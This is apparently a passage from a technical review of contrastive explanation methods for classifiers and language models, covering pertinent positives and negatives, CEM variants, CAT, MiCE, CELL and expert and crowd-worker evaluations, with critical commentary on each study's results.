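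Artelt and Hammer extend the PP method to classifiers with a squared term for each feature, such as Gaussian naive Bayes. The method works for any two-class model that adds up a separate term for each feature. With three or more classes, the kept features must give the predicted class a higher score than every other class. Each of these comparisons ranks the features differently, so sorting the features once is no longer enough.

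A bank with a linear credit model has little need for CEM, because the attribution scores and the constant already contain the pertinent positive and also show how much each feature contributed.

### When the ranking and the smallest set differ

Features that work only in combination break this link. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if C is present or if A and B are both present, and the input has all three. With a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. The PP is C, which also ranks highest. But a method that scores each feature by removing it alone gives all three a score of zero, because the output is still "yes" when any one of them is removed.

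A slightly larger example separates the Shapley ranking from the PP as well. The classifier now outputs "yes" if A and B are both present, or if C is present together with D or E. The input has all five features. Their Shapley values are 0.37 for C, 0.20 each for A and B, and 0.12 each for D and E. Adding features in that order gives:

| Features kept | Class |
|---|---|
| C | no |
| C, A | no |
| C, A, B | yes |

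Adding features in ranked order takes three to reach a sufficient set, but A and B are enough by themselves. C scores highest because it belongs to two of the three sufficient pairs, but it isn't in the pair that makes this set sufficient. A final pass that tries removing each feature would drop C. The PPs from CEM-MAF and the sets from ReX can contain unnecessary pixels for the same reason.

A feature with a low attribution score can still be necessary for the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that outputs 1 when 0.45 × x₁ + 0.1 × x₂ is at least 0.5. If both features are 1, the total is 0.55. The first feature contributes 4.5 times as much as the second, but lowering the second to 0.49 is enough to change the output. Neither feature's contribution reaches 0.5 alone, so the pertinent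 positive contains both.

### MACEM against LIME

In their 2018 tests, Dhurandhar and colleagues reported no pertinent negatives for LIME and LRP because they knew of "no really good proxies" for them. A year later, in the MACEM paper, they built proxies for both pertinent positives and pertinent negatives from LIME's scores. For a pertinent positive, they kept the features with positive scores and reset those with negative scores to their base values. For a pertinent negative, they did the reverse.

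The comparison used five datasets and two classifiers, a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees. The datasets include FICO (credit applications), Sky Survey (astronomical objects), Vertebral Column (measurements of the spine) and Olfaction (the smell of molecules). The table shows how often the substitute explanations built from LIME's scores behaved as a pertinent positive or pertinent negative should. MACEM scored 100% throughout because it returns only explanations that pass this test.

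| Dataset | PP kept the class, tree | PP kept the class, forest | PN changed the class, tree | PN changed the class, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 96% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| FICO | 91% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Sky Survey | 58% | 47% | 25% | 40% |
| Vertebral Column | 33% | 91% | 45% | 19% |
| Olfaction | 79% | 74% | 13% | 19% |

The PN results are weak evidence about LIME, because the stand-in removes evidence for the predicted class, whereas a PN adds evidence for another class. On the hospital ward where the typical patient has a fever, for example, the stand-in would reset the cough but leave the fever, because a fever is already typical there. The margin would be 1 and the class would still be "flu", although adding sputum would have changed the class. Making an input more typical will rarely change the decision when the typical input is already in the predicted class.

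The PP results are more damaging. If the classifier were linear and the scores measured contributions relative to the base values, this stand-in could never fail, because removing the evidence against a class only raises its margin. The failures must come from interactions between features, errors in LIME's linear model, or scores that use a different reference point.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also compared how MACEM and LIME rank features. They reset the top features, recorded how the predicted class's probability changed, and checked whether each method's ranking agreed with those changes. MACEM did better in 19 of 20 comparisons, though often narrowly. On German Credit with a tree, for example, the correlations for pertinent positives were 0.68 for MACEM and 0.64 for LIME. This test is fairer to LIME, which is designed to rank features, but the resets still use MACEM's base values.

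Another measure counts how many features each explanation shares with an "ideal" PP or PN. Since nobody knows the ideal, Dhurandhar and colleagues used a suitable training example close to the base values, or MACEM's own explanation if that was closer. MACEM's high scores on this measure are therefore partly circular.

The decision trees offer a better check, because anyone can read which features the tree tested. For over 80% of inputs in the two datasets examined, the PP features tended to match tests near the top of the tree, while the PN features tended to match tests near the bottom. This suggests that PPs and PNs carry different information, which a single ranking would mix together.

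### CEM-MAF against LIME and Grad-CAM

For images, Luss and colleagues compared the pertinent positives from CEM-MAF with the areas that LIME and Grad-CAM highlight. Each cell gives the average number of superpixels kept and how often the classifier still predicted the original class from them. For clothes and shoes, the counts are of individual pixels.

| Images | CEM-MAF | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
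| Faces (CelebA) | 16.0, 100% | 75.1, 30% | 17.6, 30% |
| Skin lesions | 66.7, 100% | 108.3, 100% | 95.6, 50% |
| Clothes | 62.7, 100% | 226.2, 90% | 344.0, 100% |
| Shoes | 15.7, 100% | 194.1, 100% | 202.3, 100% |

CEM-MAF's explanations were always the smallest, but LIME's also kept the class for every lesion and shoe. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that Luss and colleagues used only about ten images of each kind. They also added each method's features one at a time to see whether the classifier's confidence rose steadily. CEM-MAF scored −0.74 for faces and LIME scored 0.04, where −1 is perfect, but LIME scored slightly better for lesions and clothes.

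*Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations* (Luss and Dhurandhar, 2021) reports a larger test on 95 faces, in which LIME's explanations were made progressively smaller by increasing a penalty. When the explanations averaged 162 superpixels, the classifier still predicted the original class in 52% of cases. With about 6 superpixels, it did so in 27%. If each face was divided into 200 superpixels, as in the CEM-MAF tests, then keeping 162 of them preserved about four-fifths of the image and still failed almost half the time. Masking probably caused some of these failures, since gaps in an image can push a classifier towards another class. LIME did much better on 64 newsgroup posts, where keeping 36 words preserved the class in 95.5% of cases and keeping about four preserved it in 64%.

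The evidence on LRP is weaker. In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues compared it with CEM on brain scans from ten people, five of whom a classifier had labeled autistic. CEM's PPs mostly involved connections in the brain's visual network for four of those five people, and LRP found such connections for two. Earlier research had linked autism to unusually strong connections there, so Dhurandhar and colleagues concluded that CEM was better. But the classifier was right only 61% of the time, and an explanation that agrees with neuroscience may still misrepresent how such a classifier makes its decisions.

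### Are these tests fair?

One objection is that attribution methods aren't designed to find a set of features sufficient for the classification. LIME estimates how the output changes near the input, and Grad-CAM shows roughly which regions of the image supported the class. CEM-MAF adds superpixels until the classifier returns the original class, so its 100% follows from its stopping rule. Applying the same rule to LIME's ranking would also give 100%.

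Rankings can be usefully compared by how many features each one needs. In Kelly and Chockler's experiments, LIME's ranking needed more than three times as many pixels as ReX's, so it was worse but still useful.

The failures still matter because someone who sees a highlighted mouth in one of these maps will probably conclude that the mouth is why the network output "smiling", and the tests show that this conclusion is often wrong. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* also finds that many common attribution methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably. Despite both findings, the scores may still be accurate estimates of influence.

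PPs and PNs would do badly in a test designed for attribution scores. The flu patient's explanation omits the cough, which supplied a third of the evidence for flu. The explanation is also sensitive to small changes near the threshold. With a constant of −1.99, fever alone gives a margin of 0.01 and is the PP, but with a constant of −2, the PP is fever and cough together. In both cases, the attribution scores are 2 for fever and 1 for cough.

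Scores also have practical advantages. A developer can average them over thousands of inputs to see what a model relies on overall. LRP and Grad-CAM need little more than one backward pass through the network, while CEM may take 9,000 steps to find a PP and another 9,000 to find a PN. Exact Shapley values can be slow to compute because they require every subset of the features, which means 16 subsets for the flu classifier but about a million for German Credit's 20 features. SHAP therefore has to approximate them.

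For a given classifier, input and baseline, there is only one list of exact Shapley values, whereas there can be several pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. In practice, though, users have to choose between attribution methods, and the methods disagree. Mothilal and colleagues examined a model with over 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. LIME ranked the patient's main complaints highest, while SHAP ranked demographic features highest.

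### Testing scores for necessity and sufficiency

Counterfactual explanations offer a way to test a ranking. To measure whether a feature is necessary, Mothilal and colleagues let a counterfactual search change only that feature and record how often it succeeds. To measure sufficiency, they hold the feature fixed and let everything else change:

sufficiency = success rate with all features free − success rate with this feature fixed

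A feature scores highly if holding it fixed prevents the search from changing the class. Both tests were applied to the top three features from LIME and SHAP for 200 inputs in each of three datasets: Adult, German Credit and LendingClub loans.

On German Credit, no top feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Letting the features outside the top three change together almost always changed the class. Each top feature's sufficiency was close to zero on both Adult and German Credit. LendingClub has one dominant feature, the grade the lender gives each loan. Changing LIME's top feature, which was nearly always the grade, was usually enough to produce one counterfactual, but its sufficiency stayed below 20%.

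These figures make the scores look worse than they are. On German Credit, the test compares one feature with 17 others. It also involves generating up to eight different counterfactuals per input, and changing a yes-or-no feature can produce only one, so its necessity can't exceed one in eight however important it is. The results also depend on the counterfactual program, because if its search fails for reasons unrelated to the fixed feature, that feature looks sufficient.

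Sufficiency here also has the strong, logical meaning, so even the flu patient's fever would not be sufficient. A single feature rarely is in this sense. Fixing all the top features together is more informative, but Mothilal and colleagues report that sufficiency was still low when they did this.

Marques-Silva reports a stricter check on boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. A logic solver tested whether the feature sets from Anchors guaranteed the prediction. They failed in 99.7% of cases on German Credit and 80.5% on Adult, but only 3% on a lending dataset. Sets built from LIME and SHAP scores gave similar results. The check assumes that every combination of feature values can occur. Marques-Silva notes that later work, which ruled out some combinations, found fewer failures on average.

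When applied to one feature at a time, both tests from Mothilal and colleagues can miss features that work together. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) therefore measures necessity and sufficiency for sets of features. In the example with (A and B) or C, this would show that A and B are sufficient together, although neither is sufficient alone.

### Turning counterfactuals into scores

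Mothilal and colleagues also compute attribution scores from counterfactuals. They generate several counterfactuals for an input and score each feature by the share in which it changes. The same could be done with PNs. The stricter flu classifier had two PNs, sputum and chills, so each would score one half, and the symptoms the patient already has would score zero.

DiCE's scores can be very different from LIME's. On German Credit, the number of existing credits and the number of dependants had the highest DiCE scores and came top for 98% of inputs, but LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. The overall correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. Part of the difference arises because DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, which makes it more likely to use features that matter less. Scores from a simpler counterfactual method that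 doesn't favour variety agreed moderately well with LIME and SHAP.

### Paths of sufficient explanations

A ranking would be more useful if the class stayed the same wherever the reader stopped. Luss and Dhurandhar come close to this with the Path-Sufficient Explanations Method (PSEM). It starts from the whole input and produces a series of smaller and smaller explanations, each of which keeps the class. At step i, it minimises

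c · f(δ) + βᵢ‖δ‖₁ + η‖δ − δᵢ₋₁‖₂²

where δᵢ₋₁ is the previous explanation and no feature may exceed its value there. The formula is CEM's with one change. The squared penalty now measures the distance from the previous step, so each explanation stays close to the last, while β increases along the path to make the explanations smaller.

The order of removal matters for the patient with a cough, a fever and chills. Removing either the cough or the fever first would change the class, so only the chills can be removed first, which raises the margin from 0.5 to 2. Removing the cough next leaves only the fever, with a margin of 1. The path removes features in order of their contributions, lowest first, so it agrees with the scores for this patient. It also shows that the class stays the same after each removal.

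Running CEM several times with increasing β doesn't produce a path in which each explanation contains only superpixels from the previous one. On the 95 faces, between 38% and 52% of the superpixels in each explanation had not been in the previous, usually larger one. PSEM prevents this by design. PSEM's smallest explanations averaged 23.5 superpixels, compared with 21.5 for CEM's.

Luss and Dhurandhar argue that the path also gives more realistic scenarios. One home equity loan applicant's oldest account was 207 months old. CEM's PP reduced this to about one month, which would mean closing every older account. PSEM's explanations reduced it in steps to 192, 175, 171 and 166 months, but the last step dropped to 11 months, which is hardly more realistic than CEM's one month and far from smooth. The earlier steps are the useful ones for this applicant because they show that fairly large reductions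 would not have changed the decision.

### Where Shapley values mislead

Marques-Silva argues that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. In one example, a classifier with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 only if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0. The fourth feature is irrelevant to this decision, because the output stays 0 whatever its value, as long as the first three are 1. Yet this feature, the only irrelevant one, has the largest Shapley value at 0.17, while the others have −0.12 each.

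This happens because Shapley values average over inputs in which the other features are different. The classifier outputs 1 for three of the 16 possible inputs, all of them among the eight in which the fourth feature is 1. Learning that this feature is 1 therefore doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. That is true of the classifier in general but irrelevant to this input. Changing the baseline to zero doesn't help, since the fourth feature then gets 0.25 and the others get −0.08 each.

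Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values shouldn't be used where trust matters. The example shows that they can't be read as a list of what could change a particular decision. It doesn't show how often real models behave this way. A developer who wants to know what a model responds to on average may be satisfied with the 0.17.

PPs and PNs don't solve this case either. With zero as the base value, the blank input also gets the output 0, so the PP is empty. All four features are already present, so nothing can be added and there is no PN. The logical explanations give the right answer. The first three features together guarantee the output, and switching off any one of them changes it.

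## Text classifiers and large language models

A word has no obvious base value. Deleting it may break the sentence or change what the other words mean, as when "not" is deleted from "not good". Adding a word is even harder because there are so many options. The flu patient lacks only two symptoms, but a ten-word headline has 11 places for a new word, and BERT, a widely used language model, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. That gives roughly 330,000 ways to insert a single word or fragment, most of which make no sense.

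Suppose the flu classifier reads a doctor's note and gives a symptom the value 1 whenever its name appears:

| Note | Margin | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 2 | flu |
| Cough, fever and sputum | −0.5 | not flu |
| Cough and fever, no sputum | −0.5 | not flu |
| Cough and sputum | −2.5 | not flu |

The second note contains the familiar PN. The third note also only adds words, but a doctor would read "no sputum" as support for flu. This shows that the classifier ignores "no", which a reader can see only from the whole phrase. The last note replaces "fever" with "sputum", so it is a counterfactual, not a PN.

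Methods for text usually allow all of these edits and use a language model to keep the sentence readable. They replace a word or phrase with a mask, and the language model proposes text that fits the gap. Researchers call this infilling.

### Reporting topics as well as words

*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) presents Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text (CAT), a method for text classifiers. Like CEM-MAF, it describes changes with named attributes, in this case 42 topics such as medicine, hockey and cryptography. Separate classifiers score how strongly each topic is present in a text.

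CAT first ranks the words with an attribution method such as integrated gradients. It masks the most influential words one at a time and lets BERT fill the gaps, and it also places masks beside those words to try insertions. It then keeps the best few candidates and edits them again in the next round. (The paper calls CAT a black-box method, but integrated gradients needs the network's gradients, so a model that users can only query would need a different ranking.) The best candidate has the highest value of

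largest topic change − β × number of topics changed + λ × (highest rival score − original score) + η × fluency − ν × number of word edits

The rival score is for the new text, and the original score is for the old one. CAT reports a topic as changed, with a plus or minus sign, if its score changes by more than a threshold τ.

Chemmengath and colleagues say that the first two terms favour edits that change only a few topics but change them clearly. Their settings seem to discourage clear changes. With β = 3, each topic that passes the threshold adds a penalty of 3. If the topic scores are probabilities, as the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.3 suggest, the largest possible gain from changing a topic is 1.

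In one example, a classifier labels a headline about the owner of Kazaa, a file-sharing service, as science and technology. Replacing "File" with "Salary" in "File-Swapping" changes the label to sports. By CAT's measure, the edited headline is more about baseball, hockey and items for sale, and less about art, Windows and cryptography. Chemmengath and colleagues conclude that the classifier now treats Kazaa as a sports team, but the classifier may simply associate "salary" with sports news.

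The topics can also mislead, because they come from other models. In a pair of sentences about workers on a break, CAT replaces "break" with "lawn" and reports less "electronics". This reflects how the topic classifier responds to the word "break" and doesn't show that the classifier under study represents electronics at all. The topics also need to suit the task. Chemmengath and colleagues found that news topics often don't help explain a classifier of positive and negative reviews.

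### Training an editor for the task

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, let the user choose the foil. They train a language model, T5, as an editor by masking the words that matter most to the classifier, putting a class label in front of the text, and training T5 to restore the missing words. T5 thereby learns which words go with which label.

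To explain a decision, MiCE masks the influential words again but supplies the label of the foil. It tries four masking levels of up to 55% of the text, with 15 proposed edits at each, and keeps the three texts that score highest for the foil. It runs up to three rounds, stopping once the classifier outputs the foil. Each round after the first takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 passes through the classifier. Editing a film review took about 15 seconds.

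MiCE changed the class of every film review in the tests, editing about 17% of the words on average. For multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded 92% of the time and edited 33% of the words. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that these edits aren't strictly minimal, since part of an edit may be enough to change the classifier's decision.

Chemmengath and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 texts from each of four datasets:

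| Texts | Words changed, MiCE | Words changed, CAT | Class changed, MiCE | Class changed, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 42% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Yelp reviews | 35% | 11% | 99% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 28% | 9% | 81% | 100% |
| Sentence pairs | 25% | 7% | 100% | 100% |

CAT has an advantage where there are several classes, because it accepts the first foil it reaches. Yelp has only two classes, so the result there is more likely due to CAT editing one word at a time, while MiCE rewrites many masked phrases together. CAT took about twice as long per explanation, not counting the time needed to train MiCE's editor. MiCE's headlines were also more fluent.

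MiCE shows the edited text, and the reader has to work out what the changes have in common. These edits can be enough to suggest what a classifier relies on. In one enthusiastic film review, replacing "7/10" with "4/10" turned the prediction negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews that had needed only small edits and found that MiCE changed ratings unusually often, so the classifier was probably relying on the rating at the end of the review.

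Their most convincing case for PNs uses a flaw they planted in the training data. In 10% of the training examples for the reading questions, they put "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer. The model trained on this data was as accurate as the normal one, at 84%, so the flaw couldn't be detected from its test score. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase "interesting to note that". Attribution scores couldn't have revealed the phrase because it wasn't in the original text.

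### Contrast without classes

A chatbot's answer has no class to change. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the class with a scoring function that measures how far a new answer differs from the first. Their method, CELL, looks for a prompt x that solves

minimise f(x₀, x) such that g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

where x₀ is the original prompt, LLM(x) is the model's answer to x, f counts the edits and g is the scoring function. The user chooses g and the threshold δ. Luss and colleagues test three versions:

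- **Contradiction:** a second model estimates how likely the new answer is to contradict the first, minus how likely the first is to contradict itself.
- **Preference:** a model trained on human preferences estimates how much less helpful the new answer is as a reply to the original prompt.
- **Summary difference:** the score is 0.2 × the similarity of the two prompts + 0.8 × (1 − the similarity of the two answers). Similarity here means overlapping words and phrases.

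In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. Without the word "right-wing", it gives the opposite answer. In another, the model gives an informative answer only when the prompt asks about the most important part of its job instead of the worst part.

CELL splits the prompt into chunks of one or more words, masks a chunk and uses T5 to fill the gap, possibly with more or fewer words than before. It sends the edited prompt to the language model and scores the answer. T5 fills the gap without any information about the target answer, so the search depends on trying many edits.

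### Searching under a query budget

The simpler of the two algorithms, m-CELL, edits each chunk in turn, keeps the edit with the best score, and repeats this on the remaining chunks. With n chunks, this can take n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 edited prompts. A 20-word prompt split into single words needs at most 210, but a 400-word article could need 80,200.

The full CELL algorithm limits the number of calls to the language model. It creates a few edited prompts as starting points, edits each of them further, then concentrates on the most promising. With a budget of 50 calls, the formulas in the paper give four starting points. CELL tests one further edit of each, then three edits of each of the two best, which makes ten calls. If no answer passes the threshold, it starts again with more starting points, some made from the original prompt and some from earlier edits. It repeats this until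 an answer passes or it reaches a limit. If it reaches the limit first, it returns the best prompt so far.

Luss and colleagues tested both algorithms on 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions about moral issues for chatbots. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Scoring function | Words per chunk | Success, m-CELL | Success, CELL | Edit distance, m-CELL | Edit distance, CELL |
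|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | 85% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Preference | 2 | 90% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Preference | 3 | 88% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 56% | 58% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 59% | 71% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Contradiction | 3 | 54% | 68% | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The edit distance is the number of word edits divided by the length of the prompt. Contradictions were harder to find, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B reached a success rate of at most 79%. The high success rates for preference are less impressive than they look, because the preference model judges both answers as replies to the original prompt. An edit that merely changes the subject will therefore make the new answer score as less helpful.

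On 500 news articles from the XSum collection, m-CELL made more calls for longer articles, and Luss and colleagues had to stop it after two minutes. CELL's calls levelled off, which the researchers take as evidence that the search works well. But a budget limits the calls whether or not the search succeeds, and they don't report success rates for these articles.

### Comparison with a simple request

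As a baseline, Luss and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each prompt with as few edits as possible so that the new answer would contradict the first. They repeated the comparison at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The answers to CELL's prompts contradicted the originals in 75% to 85% of cases, compared with 12% to 15% for the baseline. Another language model rated CELL's prompt closer in meaning to the original in 51% to 61% of cases and the baseline's in 36% to 48%.

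The baseline had only one attempt per prompt, while CELL could test many edits and keep the best. CELL also searched for answers that a contradiction model would flag, and the comparison counted contradictions with the same kind of model. A fairer baseline would let Llama propose as many edits as CELL tests.

Randomness may also favour CELL. A language model can contradict its first answer even when the prompt is unchanged. If this happened 5% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one contradiction in about 40% of cases. Running the original prompt several times would show how often a contradiction attributed to an edit could arise by chance.

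Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, generate several answers to each prompt, score them with an ordinary classifier, and mask words in the prompt until the average score crosses a threshold. Stories that the older model GPT-2 wrote for the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" were negative on average. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, although many stories were still negative.

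Their samples are often too small to show whether removing a word changes the result. In a test on political leaning, they generated ten news articles per prompt and looked for words whose removal brought the share of right-leaning articles below half. If removing a word left the true share at 60%, a sample of ten would still fall below half about one time in six.

### CELL in the ICX360 toolkit

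*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's open-source Python toolkit, which includes CELL and m-CELL. Both algorithms need only the text of the model's answers, so they work with models on the user's own computer or behind a compatible web interface. The default infilling model is BART, with T5 as an alternative. Users can choose from four scoring functions. Three are similar to those described above, and the fourth tests whether the new answer no longer follows from the original prompt.

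In the toolkit's example, a user asks for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles, and the model answers "Airline". After ten of its 50 allowed calls, CELL finds that changing "best way" to "best price" changes the answer to "$1,099". The scoring function labels the new answer a contradiction, but a price doesn't contradict anything in the question. In effect, the explanation is that the model named a means of transport because the user asked for one.

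### What remains of the PP and PN

CELL's edited prompt has the same role as a PN, but CELL can also remove words, such as "right-wing", or replace them, such as "way" with "price". Goethals and colleagues' explanations can only remove words, the opposite of a PN's restriction to additions. Placing masks only between words, as CAT does for its insertions, would make CELL only add words. CELL would then explain an answer by what is absent from the prompt, but its search would probably fail more often.

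CAT, MiCE and CELL have no counterpart to the pertinent positive. ICX360 also includes MExGen, but it is an attribution method, which scores the parts of a prompt.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart. It uses delta debugging, a software testing method that programmers normally use to find the smallest input that still makes a program crash, to shorten a prompt that teaches a language model by example to turn programming requests into logical formulas. The method deletes part of the example and sends the rest to the model with two new requests. It keeps the deletion only if the model produces the same formulas as before, and does so again in a repeat test.

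Across six models, an average of 65% of the prompt's characters could be removed. The models mostly needed the labels, listed requirements and formulas, while much of the ordinary prose could be cut. Larger models generally needed less text, but a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters needed more than a Llama model with 8 billion. The remaining text is like a pertinent positive whose base value is deletion. It isn't necessarily the smallest possible, because the method guarantees only that no single remaining piece can be removed. The evidence comes from only one example prompt and two requests.

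*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines a simpler measure of sufficient context, the shortest stretch of text immediately before a word that lets a model predict the word correctly and confidently. This stretch is easy to search for, but it can't skip anything, so if the model needs one name from 500 words earlier, all 500 words count. A pertinent positive could keep the name and leave out most of the text after it.

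### When models explain themselves

Users can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested models' replies to this question on three small prediction tasks. One was to predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers first had each of seven models classify every possible combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would alter its answer.

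When asked for a counterfactual on the income task, the models suggested changes that altered the prediction 97% of the time on average. When they were asked for the smallest change, the figure fell to 36%. Without that requirement, the suggested changes were usually far larger than necessary. When asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest available value for every feature in 46% of cases. Even when asked for the smallest change, no model found it more than 32% of the time on any task.

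Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since o3 always identified the closest of four options in a separate test. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no attempt by the model to predict its own behaviour. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report better results for text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and short descriptions just enough to reverse the models' own classifications. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model succeeded for 3% of the reviews and the largest for 82%. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

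These tasks are easier because it is easy to guess that "dull" should become "engaging". The study also measures how close the edited text is to the original, but not whether a much smaller edit would have been enough. Asking the models to name the important words first made their edits look more like human explanations. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this also made the edits less faithful to the models' behaviour, but their figures are mixed. The success rate was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 tests, though it was lower in all six tests of the three largest Qwen models.

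All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Even an inaccurate self-explanation can be informative. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that a model's explanations helped both people and other language models predict its answers to altered questions, but the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

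## Tests with experts and users

A program can check whether the classifier gives a PP the same class as the full input, but finding out whether people understand the PP requires an experiment with them. In developing CEM and its successors, researchers mostly asked experts or crowd workers for their opinion. Far fewer studies have tested whether such explanations help people predict a classifier's output, catch its errors or make better decisions.

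### What experts accepted

In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues picked 45 invoices at random, 15 from each risk class, and asked experts whether the explanations suited the classifications. The experts accepted 90.3% of the PPs and 94.7% of the NPs. They also judged the features with positive scores from LIME and LRP, which served as stand-ins for PPs, and accepted 86.6% of those from LIME and 88.2% of those from LRP.

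One low-risk invoice came from a registered vendor with a DUNS number, although the company spent far more with this vendor than with others in the same country. The PP was the registration and the DUNS number, and the PN was a location in a high-risk country. The expert agreed with both, but said that a high-risk country would raise the risk because the invoice amount was already high. The high amount was in neither the PP nor the PN, so the expert needed the rest of the invoice to make sense of the explanation.

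The PPs' lead over LRP is 2.1 percentage points, or about one invoice in 45. The paper doesn't give the number of experts. Most of the percentages don't match a whole number of invoices out of 45, so they may be averages over several people. The experts saw each explanation before judging it, and it is easier to agree with a sensible reason than to think of it yourself. The network learned from risk labels assigned by the company's own invoice team, so the experts would probably have approved of any method that picked out real risk factors.

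In the brain-scan study, Dhurandhar and colleagues worked with experts to compare the explanations with earlier research on autism, rather than having them rated. For the five people classified as autistic, they linked the PPs to the visual network, and the PNs for all five involved the default mode network, a group of regions most active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the five people classified as typical. The classifier therefore seems to treat strong visual connections as evidence for autism and strong default-mode connections as evidence against it, which agrees with earlier findings.

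This agreement is weak support for CEM, because a classifier with 61% accuracy gets about four people in ten wrong. For those people, even an explanation that matches the autism literature would support a wrong classification.

The visual result may also be close to chance. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the PPs as "mostly" visual when the probability was above 0.26, but they don't define this probability. If the brain map's seven networks were equal in size and a connection counted as visual whenever either end lay in the visual network, a random connection would count with a probability of 1 − (6/7)² = 0.27. The PN result, with probabilities above 0.42, is more convincing.

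The MACEM study had a better design. Dhurandhar and colleagues gave a finance expert and a neuroscientist 50 explanations each to mark as reasonable or not, without saying which method had produced each one. The finance expert judged explanations of loan decisions, and the neuroscientist judged explanations of predictions about whether a molecule smells pleasant. The table shows how many explanations they accepted, apparently out of 50 of each kind.

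| Expert and classifier | PP, MACEM | PP, LIME | PN, MACEM | PN, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, decision tree | 41 | 34 | 39 | 15 |
| Finance, random forest | 44 | 27 | 38 | 19 |
| Smell, decision tree | 43 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| Smell, random forest | 41 | 32 | 39 | 20 |

Both experts preferred MACEM, especially for PNs, where LIME's stand-in was a poor substitute.

The experts had examined the decision trees beforehand so that their intuition would be consistent with the model, but they still often misjudged it. The finance expert judged whether each PN would really change the class. He doubted 11 of MACEM's 50 PNs for the decision tree, although all of them change the class by design. LIME's substitutes for PNs changed that tree's output only about 10% of the time, or five times in 50, but he accepted 15. The neuroscientist accepted 18 of LIME's substitutes when about seven would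 have worked. If these samples were typical, each expert approved at least ten substitutes that didn't change the class.

### Ratings from crowd workers

Luss and colleagues tested CEM-MAF in two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each survey had 100 participants, all working in information technology. In each of 24 trials, participants saw a celebrity photo, the classifier's answer and an explanation. They rated the explanation on a five-point scale, from not understanding it at all to completely understanding which features the system had used. They then saw a second explanation, from another method, and rated how much it added.

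The first survey compared CEM-MAF with LIME and Grad-CAM, and CEM-MAF did slightly better. CEM-MAF also added more to the other two methods than they added to it. The second survey showed PPs and PNs separately. The PNs received the highest ratings, and the PPs were rated about the same as Grad-CAM.

The survey presented PNs in words, such as "high cheekbones", and the other explanations as highlighted parts of the photo. Participants may therefore have preferred words to pictures, whatever the words described. Luss and colleagues themselves suggest that PNs did well because participants didn't have to interpret an image. A fairer comparison would also describe the PPs in words, for example "the mouth and part of the left cheek".

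The surveys also limited LIME to the same number of superpixels as the PP. For faces, this was far fewer than LIME normally highlights. The limit kept the pictures similar in size, but it may have lowered LIME's ratings because participants found pictures with few superpixels less useful.

The participants also could not tell whether an explanation was correct, because the words "oval face" are just as easy to read when the unreliable network that produced them is wrong.

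### Plausible or faithful?

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it matches how the model makes its decision. Expert approval and user ratings mainly measure plausibility.

An expert may reject a correct explanation, even in the flu example. For the patient whose only symptom is fever, chills are a PN. A doctor would probably reject this PN because chills are a common symptom of flu. But the PN correctly describes the classifier, so the doctor should object to the classifier instead. In a study that counts approvals, the rejection would count against the explanation. A method that simply listed well-known symptoms of the predicted illness would do better in such a study without using the classifier.

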